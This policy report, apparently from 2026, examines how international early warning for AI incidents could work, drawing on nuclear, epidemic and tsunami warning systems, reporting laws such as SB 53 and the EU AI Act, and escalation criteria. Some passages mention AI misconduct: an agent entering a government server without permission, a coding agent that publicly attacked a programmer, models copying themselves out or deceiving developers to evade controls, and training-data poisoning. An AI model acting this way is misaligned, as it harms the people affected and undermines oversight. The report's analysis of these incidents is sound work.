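With AI, attackers may not need to travel. The hackers who used Claude in 2025 went through a company in the United States, one of the most closely monitored places they could have chosen, and Anthropic caught them. Others could run an open-weight model on hardware rented in a lightly monitored country. Moving the computing this way would cost far less than moving a laboratory or a group of people. Cloud companies' records would be better evidence than any available now if they showed whether suspicious customers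 turned to lightly monitored countries after checks became stricter elsewhere.

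## How well have international warning systems worked for other dangers?

Governments have built international warning systems for nuclear accidents, epidemics and tsunamis, each after a disaster that many people abroad learned of too late. Detection has since improved a great deal. Getting governments to share what they know has been harder, especially when the news could embarrass them or cost them money.

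### Nuclear accidents

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told no other country. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off as employees left the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) gives the sequence that followed:

1. At about 10:00, the institute heard of the alarm. Forsmark evacuated most of its staff, although nobody could find a leak there.
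2. At 10:30, an emergency task force met. It soon learned of high readings at a research centre 200 km down the coast, and then in Finland and Denmark.
3. At 12:15, Sweden's defence research institute heard the news and analysed an air filter from Stockholm. The mixture of radioactive substances on it could only have come from a reactor accident.
4. By about 13:00, wind records had ruled out every Swedish reactor and left five candidate sites in the Soviet Union, one of them Chernobyl.

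Suspicion first fell on the wrong plant, Ignalina in Lithuania, which is much closer to Sweden, according to *Nuclear plant safety* from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Even so, Swedish experts needed only three hours to work out what had happened and roughly where, with no help from Moscow. They had suitable equipment because the defence institute had designed its air filters to check that countries were obeying bans on nuclear tests.

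Sweden could have known about the Chernobyl fallout a day earlier. Some of its 25 permanent radiation stations registered rising levels on 27 April, but the institute only began collecting their readings systematically after the Forsmark alarm.

The warning still came in time to help. Farmers in the worst-affected areas kept their dairy cows indoors, and radioactive iodine in commercial milk stayed well below the Swedish limit. Many children around Chernobyl drank contaminated milk. Stephen Burns, an American nuclear regulator, writes in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 101* (2018) that the accident has caused about 4,000 cases of thyroid cancer.

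Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, governments adopted two treaties. The first, the *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986), covers accidents that release radioactive material or are likely to. It applies if the release has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The country responsible must then notify the IAEA and the countries at risk "forthwith", and promptly send what it knows about the cause, the weather and the likely path of the release. Every member must keep a contact point open at all hours. The treaty does not require countries to report accidents with nuclear weapons, but they may do so voluntarily.

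The second treaty, the *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986), lets a country ask any other member for experts, equipment or medical care. The country it asks must promptly say whether it can help but is not obliged to help. The requesting government directs the work on its own territory.

The notification treaty has 136 parties, four of them international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. Its main weakness is that the country where an accident happens largely decides whether the accident matters to other countries. Burns quotes another nuclear lawyer's complaint that the two treaties are full of "weasel words", and says it is unclear whether the Soviet Union would have reported Chernobyl even if the notification treaty had been in force.

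A smaller release in 2017 tested the treaty. That autumn, monitors in at least 14 European countries detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that does not normally occur in air. *Detection of traces of ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France*, by the French nuclear regulator ASN, reports that simulations by several institutes all pointed to Russia's southern Urals, but that no country had told the IAEA it was the source, although the treaty requires this. Russia's nuclear corporation said levels were normal, but weeks later the country's weather service reported extreme readings in the Urals, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Denies Nuclear Incident as Monitors Record Abnormal Radiation Levels* (2017). Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* (2019) reports that a 2019 study traced the plume to the Mayak reprocessing plant, but that Russian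 officials still denied responsibility. An international commission investigated the release but could not reach a joint conclusion, which ENSREG, the group of European nuclear regulators, said it regretted.

The concentrations in the rest of Europe were too low to harm anyone, so Russia could have argued that the release had no safety significance abroad and that it had no legal duty to report. The treaty gives other governments no quick way to overrule such a judgement. They still found the probable source, as Sweden had in 1986, because radioactive material drifts across borders and anyone with a filter can collect it.

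Countries also share reports of nuclear near misses. In 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania while the control panel showed it as closed, and part of the reactor core melted. The same fault had already occurred at plants in Ohio and Switzerland, where operators noticed it in time. Burns recounts that the American regulator had received the Ohio report but did not pass its lesson on to Three Mile Island, and that it learned of the Swiss case only after the accident. Western countries approved a shared incident reporting system in 1981, and the IAEA extended it to its members with nuclear power in 1983. Collecting reports alone could not have prevented the Three Mile Island accident, because the regulator already had the Ohio report.

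### Epidemics

The first known cases of SARS, a severe lung infection, appeared in southern China in November 2002. International rules at the time covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no duty to report a new disease. It informed the World Health Organization (WHO) on 11 February 2003, when it had counted 305 cases and five deaths. By July, when the outbreak ended, SARS had infected about 8,100 people in more than two dozen countries and killed 774.

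WHO's members responded by rewriting the International Health Regulations in 2005. Instead of relying on a short list of diseases, officials must now ask four questions about any worrying event:

- Is its impact on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

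If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. Governments must always report even a single case of smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS or a new type of human influenza. WHO may also act on reports from doctors, journalists or other unofficial sources. If it asks a government about such a report, the government must give a first reply within 24 hours.

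Under these rules, a government has less freedom to decide that an outbreak does not concern other countries than it has with a nuclear accident. A serious and unexpected outbreak must be reported even if it has not spread abroad. But the 24-hour reporting deadline starts only once officials have assessed the event. The regulations allow up to 48 hours to assess an urgent report, and if a country's clinics miss the first cases, neither period may start for weeks.

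The COVID-19 pandemic was the hardest test of the International Health Regulations. On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China found a public notice from Wuhan's health authority about cases of pneumonia with an unknown cause. WHO asked the Chinese government about it the next day and received a reply on 3 January, later than the rules allow. At least one Chinese laboratory had decoded the virus's genome by 2 January, but scientists did not publish it until 11 January. Laboratories elsewhere spent those nine days without the genome they needed to develop tests and vaccines.

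China's delays explain only part of what went wrong. WHO declared an international emergency, at the time its highest level of alarm, on 30 January. Many governments did little until March, and the regulations could not force them to act on the warning.

Countries have since amended the International Health Regulations, which have 196 states parties (WHO, *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force*, 2025). The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 and add a new top level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", to distinguish the worst outbreaks from lesser ones. Amendments to the regulations bind every member that does not object by a deadline, so they are much quicker to adopt than a treaty that each country must ratify. The United States set this round of amendments in motion (Burci, *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*, 2026). According to the South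 Centre (2025), it then formally rejected them and is not bound by them, and a few other countries also opted out, mainly to protect their sovereignty over health. In January 2026 the United States also left WHO, a year after giving notice.

A separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, has moved more slowly. WHO's members adopted it in May 2025, but countries cannot sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and other benefits from them. On 1 May 2026 they agreed that they needed more time (WHO, 2026). Later that month the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, asked for a result by its 2027 annual meeting or at an earlier special session, according to PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas.

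### Tsunamis

On 26 December 2004, an earthquake of magnitude 9.1 off Sumatra set off a tsunami that killed about 230,000 people in 14 countries. The first waves struck the Indonesian province of Aceh within about 20 minutes. They took roughly two hours to reach Sri Lanka, where more than 30,000 people died, and about seven to reach Somalia. Scientists at a warning centre in Hawaii had detected the earthquake within minutes. They underestimated its size at first, but the greater problem was that they served the Pacific and had no established way to alert governments around the Indian Ocean. Most of those governments could not have warned people on their own beaches anyway.

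Countries around the ocean then built a warning system under UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency. Since 2011, centres in Australia, India and Indonesia have analysed undersea earthquakes of about magnitude 6.5 or more and sent forecasts to national centres, which decide whether to warn the public. No treaty requires governments to report, but they voluntarily share data from seismometers and tide gauges. They have little reason to withhold it, because a large earthquake can't be hidden, no country is blamed for one, and sharing the readings does a country almost no harm.

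The tsunami warning system has worked best for coasts far from the earthquake. When an earthquake of magnitude 8.6 struck off Sumatra in April 2012, warnings went out within minutes. The waves were small, but in the city of Banda Aceh people fled by car and motorbike and jammed the roads. In September 2018, an earthquake struck close to the Indonesian city of Palu. The national centre issued an alert in about five minutes, but the first waves arrived about as quickly, and more than 4,000 people died in the earthquake, tsunami and landslides.

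In December 2018, part of the volcano Anak Krakatau slid into the sea and caused a tsunami that killed more than 400 people on Java and Sumatra. There was no official warning, because the warning system was designed to detect large earthquakes and there had not been one. A system that monitors only the usual cause of a disaster misses disasters of the same kind that have other causes.

### How quickly do countries find outbreaks?

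The best figures on how quickly dangers are detected come from disease outbreaks. *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (Chan, Brewer, Madoff and colleagues, 2010) examined outbreaks that WHO had verified between 1996 and 2009. The median time from the estimated start of an outbreak to its discovery fell from 29.5 days to 13.5, and the median time to the first public report fell from 40 days to 19. If an outbreak doubles in size every week, it is about a fifth of the size when found 16 days earlier.

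Much of the period came before the new regulations took effect in 2007, so they cannot explain the whole improvement. The spread of the internet is at least as likely a cause. The study covers only outbreaks that somebody eventually found and WHO confirmed, so the true delays were probably longer.

Public health experts have since proposed a standard called 7-1-7: detect an outbreak within seven days of its start, notify the responsible health authority within one more day, and complete the first steps of the response within another seven. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response to public health threats in five countries* (Bochner and colleagues, 2023) applied the standard to 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda.

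| Step | Target | Events that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 7 days | 54% |
| Notification | 1 day | 71% |
| Early response | 7 days | 49% |
| All three | 15 days in total | 27% |

Notification went best, but it meant telling the country's own health officials, who would not respond with a trade ban. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how quickly those officials would have told foreigners. The sample is also small, and countries that let outsiders study their delays may be better prepared than those that don't. The standard is useful mainly because it shows where delays occur. A country that takes three weeks to detect an outbreak needs better clinics and laboratories, but if the delay is in reporting, it may need a change in political leadership.

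### Why governments stay silent

South Africa reported a heavily mutated coronavirus, later named Omicron, on 24 November 2021. Within days, Britain, the United States and the European Union restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that other countries were punishing it for its skill in sequencing viruses. Cancelled flights also held up supplies that its laboratories needed to study the variant. The bans had little chance of keeping Omicron out, since Dutch scientists soon found it in samples taken five days before South Africa's report.

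An outbreak can cost a country far more in lost trade and tourism than the outbreak itself seems to justify. In 1994, plague killed about 50 people in the Indian city of Surat, and by common estimates India lost roughly $2 billion in trade and tourism.

Suppose an invented country, Arden, is deciding whether to report an outbreak. Reporting it would lead to trade and travel bans that cost Arden $500 million, but would also bring foreign help worth $100 million, for a net cost of $400 million. If Arden says nothing and nobody finds out, it loses nothing beyond the harm from the outbreak itself. If others do find out, the bans last longer and Arden loses $800 million. Silence has a lower expected cost if the chance of discovery is below 50%.

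| Change | Net cost of reporting | Reporting is cheaper if the chance of discovery exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | $400 million | 50% |
| Bans after a report cost half as much | $150 million | 19% |
| Foreign help is worth $300 million | $200 million | 25% |

Outsiders can encourage reporting by limiting bans, offering more help or making discovery more likely. The International Health Regulations try to limit bans. A country that goes well beyond WHO's advice must explain why within 48 hours, but it faces no penalty if it keeps the ban. WHO's advice against blanket travel bans had little effect during Omicron.

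Making discovery more likely has worked better. ProMED, an email service for outbreak reports, began in 1994, and Canada launched a system that scans world news for signs of disease a few years later. WHO has long estimated that more than 60% of its first outbreak reports come from unofficial sources. On 10 February 2003, ProMED published a question about deaths in Guangdong, the province where SARS began. China reported to WHO the next day. The timing suggests that outside attention mattered, though this is one case and China may have been about to report anyway.

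Malani and Laxminarayan (2011), in *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, used game theory to study whether governments report outbreaks. They concluded that unofficial surveillance is an important way to make outbreaks public and is unlikely to discourage governments from reporting. They also found that some trade sanctions can encourage openness. If other countries restrict trade with a place they merely suspect of hiding an outbreak, its government loses more by staying silent, and reporting honestly adds less to its losses. This result is theoretical and depends on other governments suspecting the right places. A government that faces bans whether or not it has an outbreak could reasonably conclude that it has nothing to gain from honesty.

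### Do disasters produce cooperation?

Chernobyl, the favourite example of people who expect a serious AI accident to bring governments together, led to two treaties quickly partly because officials had done much of the work beforehand. After Three Mile Island, the IAEA set up a group of experts on emergency help, which produced guidelines in 1984 and 1985. According to Burns, both treaties built on these guidelines. Negotiators also made their task easier by using flexible wording and putting off the harder question of how safe reactors should be. Governments did not adopt a treaty on that question until 1994, and critics considered it too weak.

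The newsletter The Option Space compares Chernobyl with other crises and finds that a disaster is more likely to lead to an agreement when its cause is clear, its harm crosses borders, countries' interests align, a solution is ready, and a trusted organisation already exists to run the talks. Three Mile Island did little harm outside the plant and produced no treaty. COVID-19 harmed every country, but governments disagreed about its origin and rich ones bought vaccines for themselves first. The talks on the Pandemic Agreement took more than three years, even with WHO hosting them.

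The pattern is plausible, but it comes from a handful of well-known cases, and the newsletter calls it a rough map. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan shows the difficulty. It received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan. The difference could be due to less cross-border harm or to the main treaties already being in place. However, Japan had not put one of those treaties into practice, according to an IAEA report described in *Nuclear watchdog slams Japan reaction to Fukushima*.

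None of these cases supports waiting for a disaster. The 1986 negotiators could make use of the public's shock because they already had a draft and a place to meet, both of which had taken years to set up.

### Where AI differs

In the nuclear and disease systems, governments must report incidents, and they usually run or inspect the power stations and hospitals where those incidents start. With AI, private companies hold most of the evidence. A treaty that gave governments 24 hours to report an AI incident could fail without any government breaking it, because the 24 hours might not start until a company disclosed the incident. OpenAI, for example, took weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

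Companies have their own reasons not to report incidents, including the risk of lawsuits, lost customers and lower share prices. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* adds that firms resist committing to precise triggers because vagueness preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors. It also notes that nuclear and health officials built trust over decades of practice, whereas AI may allow less time and its incidents are harder to categorize. For instance, it would be hard to rate the severity of an incident in which a model copied itself to an outside computer and then did nothing.

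AI incidents may also leave no physical trace. An air filter in Sweden was enough to identify a reactor accident more than 1,000 km away, but a model that deceives its testers inside a company's data centre emits nothing that such equipment could detect. The Option Space notes that even when the harm is visible, investigators may struggle to tell whether it came from the model's own behaviour, a customer's use of it or an attacker. In Arden's terms, the low chance of discovery makes silence more attractive. Victims' own records help with break-ins, as the Hugging Face case showed, but not with dangers that have not yet left the laboratory.

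Finally, rivals can gain from what a country reports. A virus's genome helps every country make tests, and a government can announce a radioactive leak without revealing how to build a better reactor. But competitors may learn what a developer has achieved from a useful report on a dangerous AI ability, and attackers may learn what to try. A genome can also help someone recreate a virus, but this problem is likely to arise much more often with AI, and between governments that see each other as military rivals.

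These differences matter less for some AI incidents than for others. If an update to a widely used model starts to crash hospital computers, customers in many countries will notice within hours, and a public warning will give rivals almost nothing. Governments could probably share news of this failure nearly as freely as they share earthquake readings. A secret test result showing that a model can help make a pathogen would be much harder to share, because other countries may not discover the danger on their own and a warning could give rivals useful information.

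## What would international early warning for AI require?

A warning about AI has to pass through five steps to protect anyone in another country. Someone has to notice a sign of danger, a rule has to make it reportable, a designated office has to receive the report, that office has to tell other countries, and someone in those countries has to be able to act before the harm arrives. If each step works nine times in ten, independently of the others, about 59% of warnings get through. If one of the five works only one time in five, the figure falls to 13%, and perfecting the other four would raise it only to 20%.

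### Who notices?

AI developers see most of the early signs of danger but have the least reason to report them. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem "detection asymmetry". A developer may see a customer get help with a chemical weapon and never learn whether he built it, while the police who find the weapon may never learn that a model helped. Gomez and her co-authors consider this a strong argument for compulsory reporting, since nobody else can supply the developer's information.

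Some dangers leave no evidence in any AI developer's data. A network of more than 280 websites linked to Russian military intelligence published disinformation so that AI companies would collect it as training data. An audit later found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's claims 33% of the time. Intelligence agencies, journalists and outside auditors uncovered the wider Russian campaign. Gomez and colleagues conclude that developers would have missed it even if they had pooled all their data. A warning system that relied only on AI companies could also miss attackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines.

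### What companies must report, and how soon

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how quickly. China's 2025 guide to emergencies in generative AI services is also voluntary, but general cybersecurity rules that took effect that November set binding reporting deadlines.

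The last column of the table shows how much a problem that doubles every two days would grow before the deadline.

| Rule | First report due within | Growth by then |
|---|---|---|
| China: larger cybersecurity incidents at critical infrastructure | 1 hour | Almost none |
| China: larger cybersecurity incidents at most other organisations | 4 hours | 1.1 times |
| California: imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 1.4 times |
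| EU code: serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 times |
| New York: critical safety incidents | 72 hours | 2.8 times |
| EU code: serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days | 5.7 times |
| EU code: deaths | 10 days | 32 times |
| California: other critical safety incidents | 15 days | 181 times |
| EU code: other serious harm | 15 days | 181 times |

A short deadline is useful only if the rule covers the incident. China's fastest deadlines apply to attacks on computer networks and network failures. A hospital hit by AI-assisted ransomware would have to report within hours, but a developer whose private test showed that its model could help make a pathogen probably would not. The deadlines also start only when the company learns of the incident, and OpenAI took up to 54 days to learn of the Medicare breach.

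Reports also need to be comparable. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a common reporting format in February 2025. It has 29 items, seven of them compulsory, about what happened, who suffered harm and which AI system was involved. If every country used it, an official in Canada could see that a Korean report and a French one described the same fault. But nobody is obliged to use it, and it sets no deadline and names no office to receive reports. Laws and databases still differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident.

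### When should other countries hear about it?

Most incidents that a company reports at home do not concern foreign governments. Gomez and colleagues drew up eight criteria for picking out those that do. They started with 27 candidates from AI laws, incident databases and the rules for epidemics, nuclear accidents, cybersecurity and banking, and kept the ones that recurred across several fields. An official would go through them in order:

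1. Was AI a cause, and how confident is anyone of that?
2. Do existing rules exclude this kind of incident, as many exclude military uses?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leave the developer's hands, or did the developer lose control of it?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach the top two levels of a five-level scale?
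6. Does containing it require several countries to coordinate?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that will affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness other developers or countries share?

Each incident gets one of three results: "escalate" (countries need to coordinate), "alert" (some countries need information or help) or "discard" (nobody abroad needs to act). If the answer to the third question is yes, the incident escalates at once, whether or not it has hurt anyone. Otherwise, it generally escalates only if the harm is severe and containing it takes more than one country. Near misses and milder cross-border incidents lead to an alert.

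The researchers then tried the criteria on ten incidents, asking what evidence officials would have had at different times.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | The 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude; mass production of sexual deepfakes with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; the Russian websites aimed at training data |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work |
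| Discard (3) | An alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin; an army's use of AI to choose targets; OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

Of the five incidents that escalated, only the espionage campaign involved a danger that could plausibly shut down critical systems. The other four concerned manipulation or psychological harm, and two of them escalated on grounds that depended heavily on judgement. Neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached the fourth level in any single category of the severity scale, which has no good category for distress or loss of dignity, but the researchers assessed many cases together and judged the whole to be severe.

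The ricin case is the most worrying result. Indian authorities stopped the alleged plot, but nobody confirmed that the accused had used AI, so the case failed the first test. In a real attack, AI's role might be one of the last things investigators establish. Gomez and colleagues left attackers' intent out of their criteria partly because officials can rarely determine it early, and the same reasoning counts against making AI's role the first test. The test can be defended on the grounds that an AI warning system could not handle every poisoning in the world, and police and health agencies already have their own channels. But those agencies would need to ask whether a model had helped, and tell someone if it had.

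Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that ten incidents cannot represent every risk and that other assessors might have decided differently. The same team wrote and tested the criteria. A harder test would have officials from several countries grade the same incidents separately, because the system fails if the country with the evidence chooses "discard" where its neighbour would have chosen "escalate".

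### Why current triggers miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues also found four faults in existing rules, mainly the EU AI Act and SB 53, that would cause officials to miss incidents. The worst for catastrophic risk is requiring a report only after harm is confirmed. If thieves copy a frontier model's weights, SB 53 requires the developer to report it only if the theft has led to harm such as death or injury. The developer can detect the theft but can't see what the thieves do with the weights, so it may never learn that it must report. By the time anyone can prove that the theft led to harm, it is too late for other countries to prepare.

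All four categories of serious incident in the EU AI Act also require harm to have happened already, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. The code of practice is somewhat better because it lists the theft or escape of model weights among the cybersecurity breaches that companies must report within five days. SB 53 has only one reporting trigger that doesn't require confirmed harm, and it covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls.

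The researchers propose escalating before any harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. They took the idea from the International Health Regulations, under which even a single case of smallpox must be reported.

Another fault is that the rules assess incidents one at a time. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour, but no single image would have met a threshold for severe harm. Similarly, suppose a flaw in a widely used medical model contributes to two deaths in each of 30 countries. The total of 60 exceeds the threshold of 50 in California's SB 53, but that law counts only harm from a single incident, and each health ministry sees only two deaths. The EU's rules for financial firms, known as DORA, address this by requiring firms to add together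 related computer failures with the same root cause.

Some thresholds are also too vague to apply quickly. Under the EU AI Act, a company may have to decide whether an incident infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", which could take lawyers weeks. SB 53's thresholds are much clearer but so high that a breach affecting 10,000 people could fall below them. DORA uses more practical criteria, including more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption and effects in at least two EU countries.

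The remaining fault concerns harm that has no clear beginning or end, and so no single event to report. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly half a million people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Gomez and colleagues propose tracking the normal rate of such harm and reporting an abnormal rise, as banks do with fraud losses. Such tracking matters less for catastrophes, which tend to be sudden, but a rise in failed break-ins or in requests for help with pathogens might be an early sign of one.

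The Medicare breach shows how better criteria could help. AI incident laws probably didn't require OpenAI to report it, since nobody was killed or injured and nothing suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI to get past its controls. Under the eight criteria, AI was clearly the cause and no exclusion applies. If an agent entering a foreign government's server uninvited counts as a loss of control, the breach would be escalated immediately. If not, it would still lead to an alert, because only Services Australia could fix the flaw, only OpenAI knew what the agent had done, and agents had also got into other organisations.

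The ten test cases don't show which result is right. The espionage campaign led to immediate escalation even though Anthropic could still close the hackers' accounts, while the coding agent that turned on a programmer led only to an alert. Either result would have meant telling Australia. However, the criteria set no deadline, and they don't help until the developer notices the incident.

### Twenty false alarms for two real ones

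A system that doesn't wait for confirmed harm will raise more false alarms. Suppose an office receives 1,000 reports a year, two of them grave. Its screening method catches 95% of grave cases and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

- true alarms: 2 × 0.95 = 1.9
- false alarms: 998 × 0.02 = about 20

Ordinary reports outnumber grave ones by 499 to 1, so even a small error rate on ordinary reports makes most alarms false. Only about 9% of alarms are real. Any ten alarms in a row have a 40% chance of all being false, and after such a run the staff might well stop taking them seriously.

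Checking the screen's results helps a great deal. The table compares the screen alone with two such checks. One is a review by experts who confirm 95% of the real alarms and 10% of the false ones. The other is to wait until a second country, using an equally good screen on its own evidence, flags the same incident.

| Method | True alarms a year | False alarms a year | Chance that an alarm is real |
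|---|---|---|---|
| Screen alone | 1.9 | 20 | 9% |
| Screen and expert review | 1.8 | 2.0 | 47% |
| Screens in two countries | 1.8 | 0.4 | 82% |

Two countries that share unconfirmed suspicions can therefore learn far more than either could alone. The calculation assumes that their errors are independent, which they would not be if both relied on the same company's account. Many grave incidents would also show up in only one country at first. Each extra check takes time and misses some real cases. The chance of missing at least one of the two grave incidents rises from about 10% with the screen alone to 19% with either kind of confirmation.

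Twenty false alarms a year may be tolerable if each one leads only to a few phone calls. If acting on a real alarm would prevent $100 million of damage, an unconfirmed alarm with a 9% chance of being real justifies precautions costing up to about $9 million. That would cover a weekend of checking hospital servers, but not shutting down a country's banks. Governments could therefore share weak evidence early, label it as weak, and reserve expensive measures for confirmed alarms.

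If 20 countries each forwarded every alarm from a screen like this one, a central office would receive about 440 a year, of which 38 would be real. National offices would therefore have to do some of the checking. Nobody knows the true numbers for AI, and an office could estimate them only by recording which of its alarms turned out to be real.

### Which office receives the warning?

Companies report to the emergency services office in California, a new office within the financial regulator in New York, the European Commission's AI Office in the EU, and mainly the cyberspace and police authorities in China. SB 53 allows California's office to pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. A company in San Francisco could promptly report an incident that endangered Kenyan hospitals, and California could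 follow the law in handling the report, without anyone in Nairobi hearing about it.

Even a company that wants to warn a foreign government needs to know whom to contact. OpenAI sent its message about the Medicare breach to a mailbox for tips from the public. Every member of the nuclear notification treaty has a contact point open at all hours. Governments could copy this for AI without first agreeing on what counts as an incident. They would need a list of phone numbers, people to answer calls at night and a regular test call.

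### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to set up a direct contact for AI incidents. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, proposed it to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the contact would cover incidents serious enough to be national security events. Bessent presented it as a way to communicate rather than a treaty, and the Americans kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks.

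Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended five days later. The White House then announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The Chinese statement says the same channel is for "AI incidents" (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026). Both governments also announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by the end of November.

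Neither statement defines an incident. By 17 November, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, what would qualify for an alert or how either side should respond to one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the meeting does not seem to have settled these questions. Trump said afterwards that both leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that they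 are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The channel would probably be most useful for preventing a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Suppose an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company, much as OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare website. Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American servers. A call within the hour could explain that it was an accident and how to block it, while revealing almost no sensitive information. The call would have to come before China reacted, so the caller could not wait for a full investigation. EconoTimes reports that Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack both shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could still misread a technical failure as an attack.

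Using the channel to warn of a danger to both countries, such as stolen weights, would require more trust. Bessent himself said after the summit that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. Under the proposed threshold, a breach as minor as the Medicare one would probably not count as a national security event, so officials might get no practice with small incidents before a serious one. The other 190 or so governments would get no warning through the channel unless one of the two passed it on.

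### Singapore's proposal

At an online meeting of leaders hosted by Finland and Norway on 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a scheme for more ordinary AI failures. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) summarises the remarks his office published.

Wong's pilot would collect reports from the governments, businesses and others that use AI. He argued that most information about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, who may not hear about what goes wrong in use. The reports would cover serious failures and near misses, including events that no current law requires anyone to report. Interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and the details to record, then look for secure ways to exchange reports. They would decide on a wider scheme only after seeing what went wrong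 in the trial. Wong cited aviation, where reviewing near misses has helped improve safety standards.

A voluntary reporting scheme could catch a medical model linked to two deaths in each of 30 countries, since a pilot with only ten of those countries would have 20 similar deaths on file. It would be less useful for dangers that appear before release, when a model has no outside users. It also depends on people reporting their own failures, and those who do may not be typical. AI failures can also be harder to investigate than aircraft accidents. Investigators can usually recover the aircraft and its flight recorder, but a hospital that rents a model may have no record of why the model gave a particular answer.

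Finland and Norway said experts from interested countries would discuss ways to improve AI safety. They gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted Singapore's pilot.

### What a warning gives away

Sharing reports could reveal trade secrets, military weaknesses or knowledge that helps attackers, so governments and companies may object to it. But recipients rarely need the most sensitive part of a report to protect themselves.

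| Danger | What recipients need to know | What the sender can usually withhold |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in widely used software | The product, the affected versions and the repair | A working attack |
| An agent that has entered foreign servers | The addresses, times and data involved | The agent's design and training |
| Stolen model weights | The model's abilities and which defences to strengthen | How the developer built it and how the thieves got in |
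| A model that can help make a pathogen | Which laboratory supplies to control more closely | The pathogen, the questions and the answers |

Software companies have handled flaws in roughly this way for decades. Researchers tell the maker privately and publish the details only after a fix is available. Attackers can still learn from a published fix, but they could do that without an international warning system.

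The more offices receive a warning, the more likely it is to leak. If each office has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 5% with five offices and 26% with thirty. It therefore makes sense to send instructions widely but share the evidence behind them with very few offices. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggested that the United States and China could begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal no sensitive details, although EconoTimes reports that he also expects distrust to be an obstacle. Wong's proposal also allows for security and commercial concerns.

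Recipients may not believe a warning that contains little evidence. If American officials told China to install a particular update that day and refused to say why, Chinese engineers might reasonably suspect that the update contained a back door. A warning is more credible if recipients can check the claim on their own machines. Services Australia, for example, confirmed the flaw in its website within four days of reading OpenAI's email.

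No such check is available for a pathogen. If a government warned that a particular downloadable model gives real help in making one, terrorists would learn which model to download, and nobody could recall the copies. The case for secrecy is therefore strong, and the government might do best to warn only the few countries whose companies make DNA to order, or to ask for tighter controls without naming the model. The case is much weaker for a closed model, because the developer can usually block the dangerous answers before sending the warning.

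### Is there time to act?

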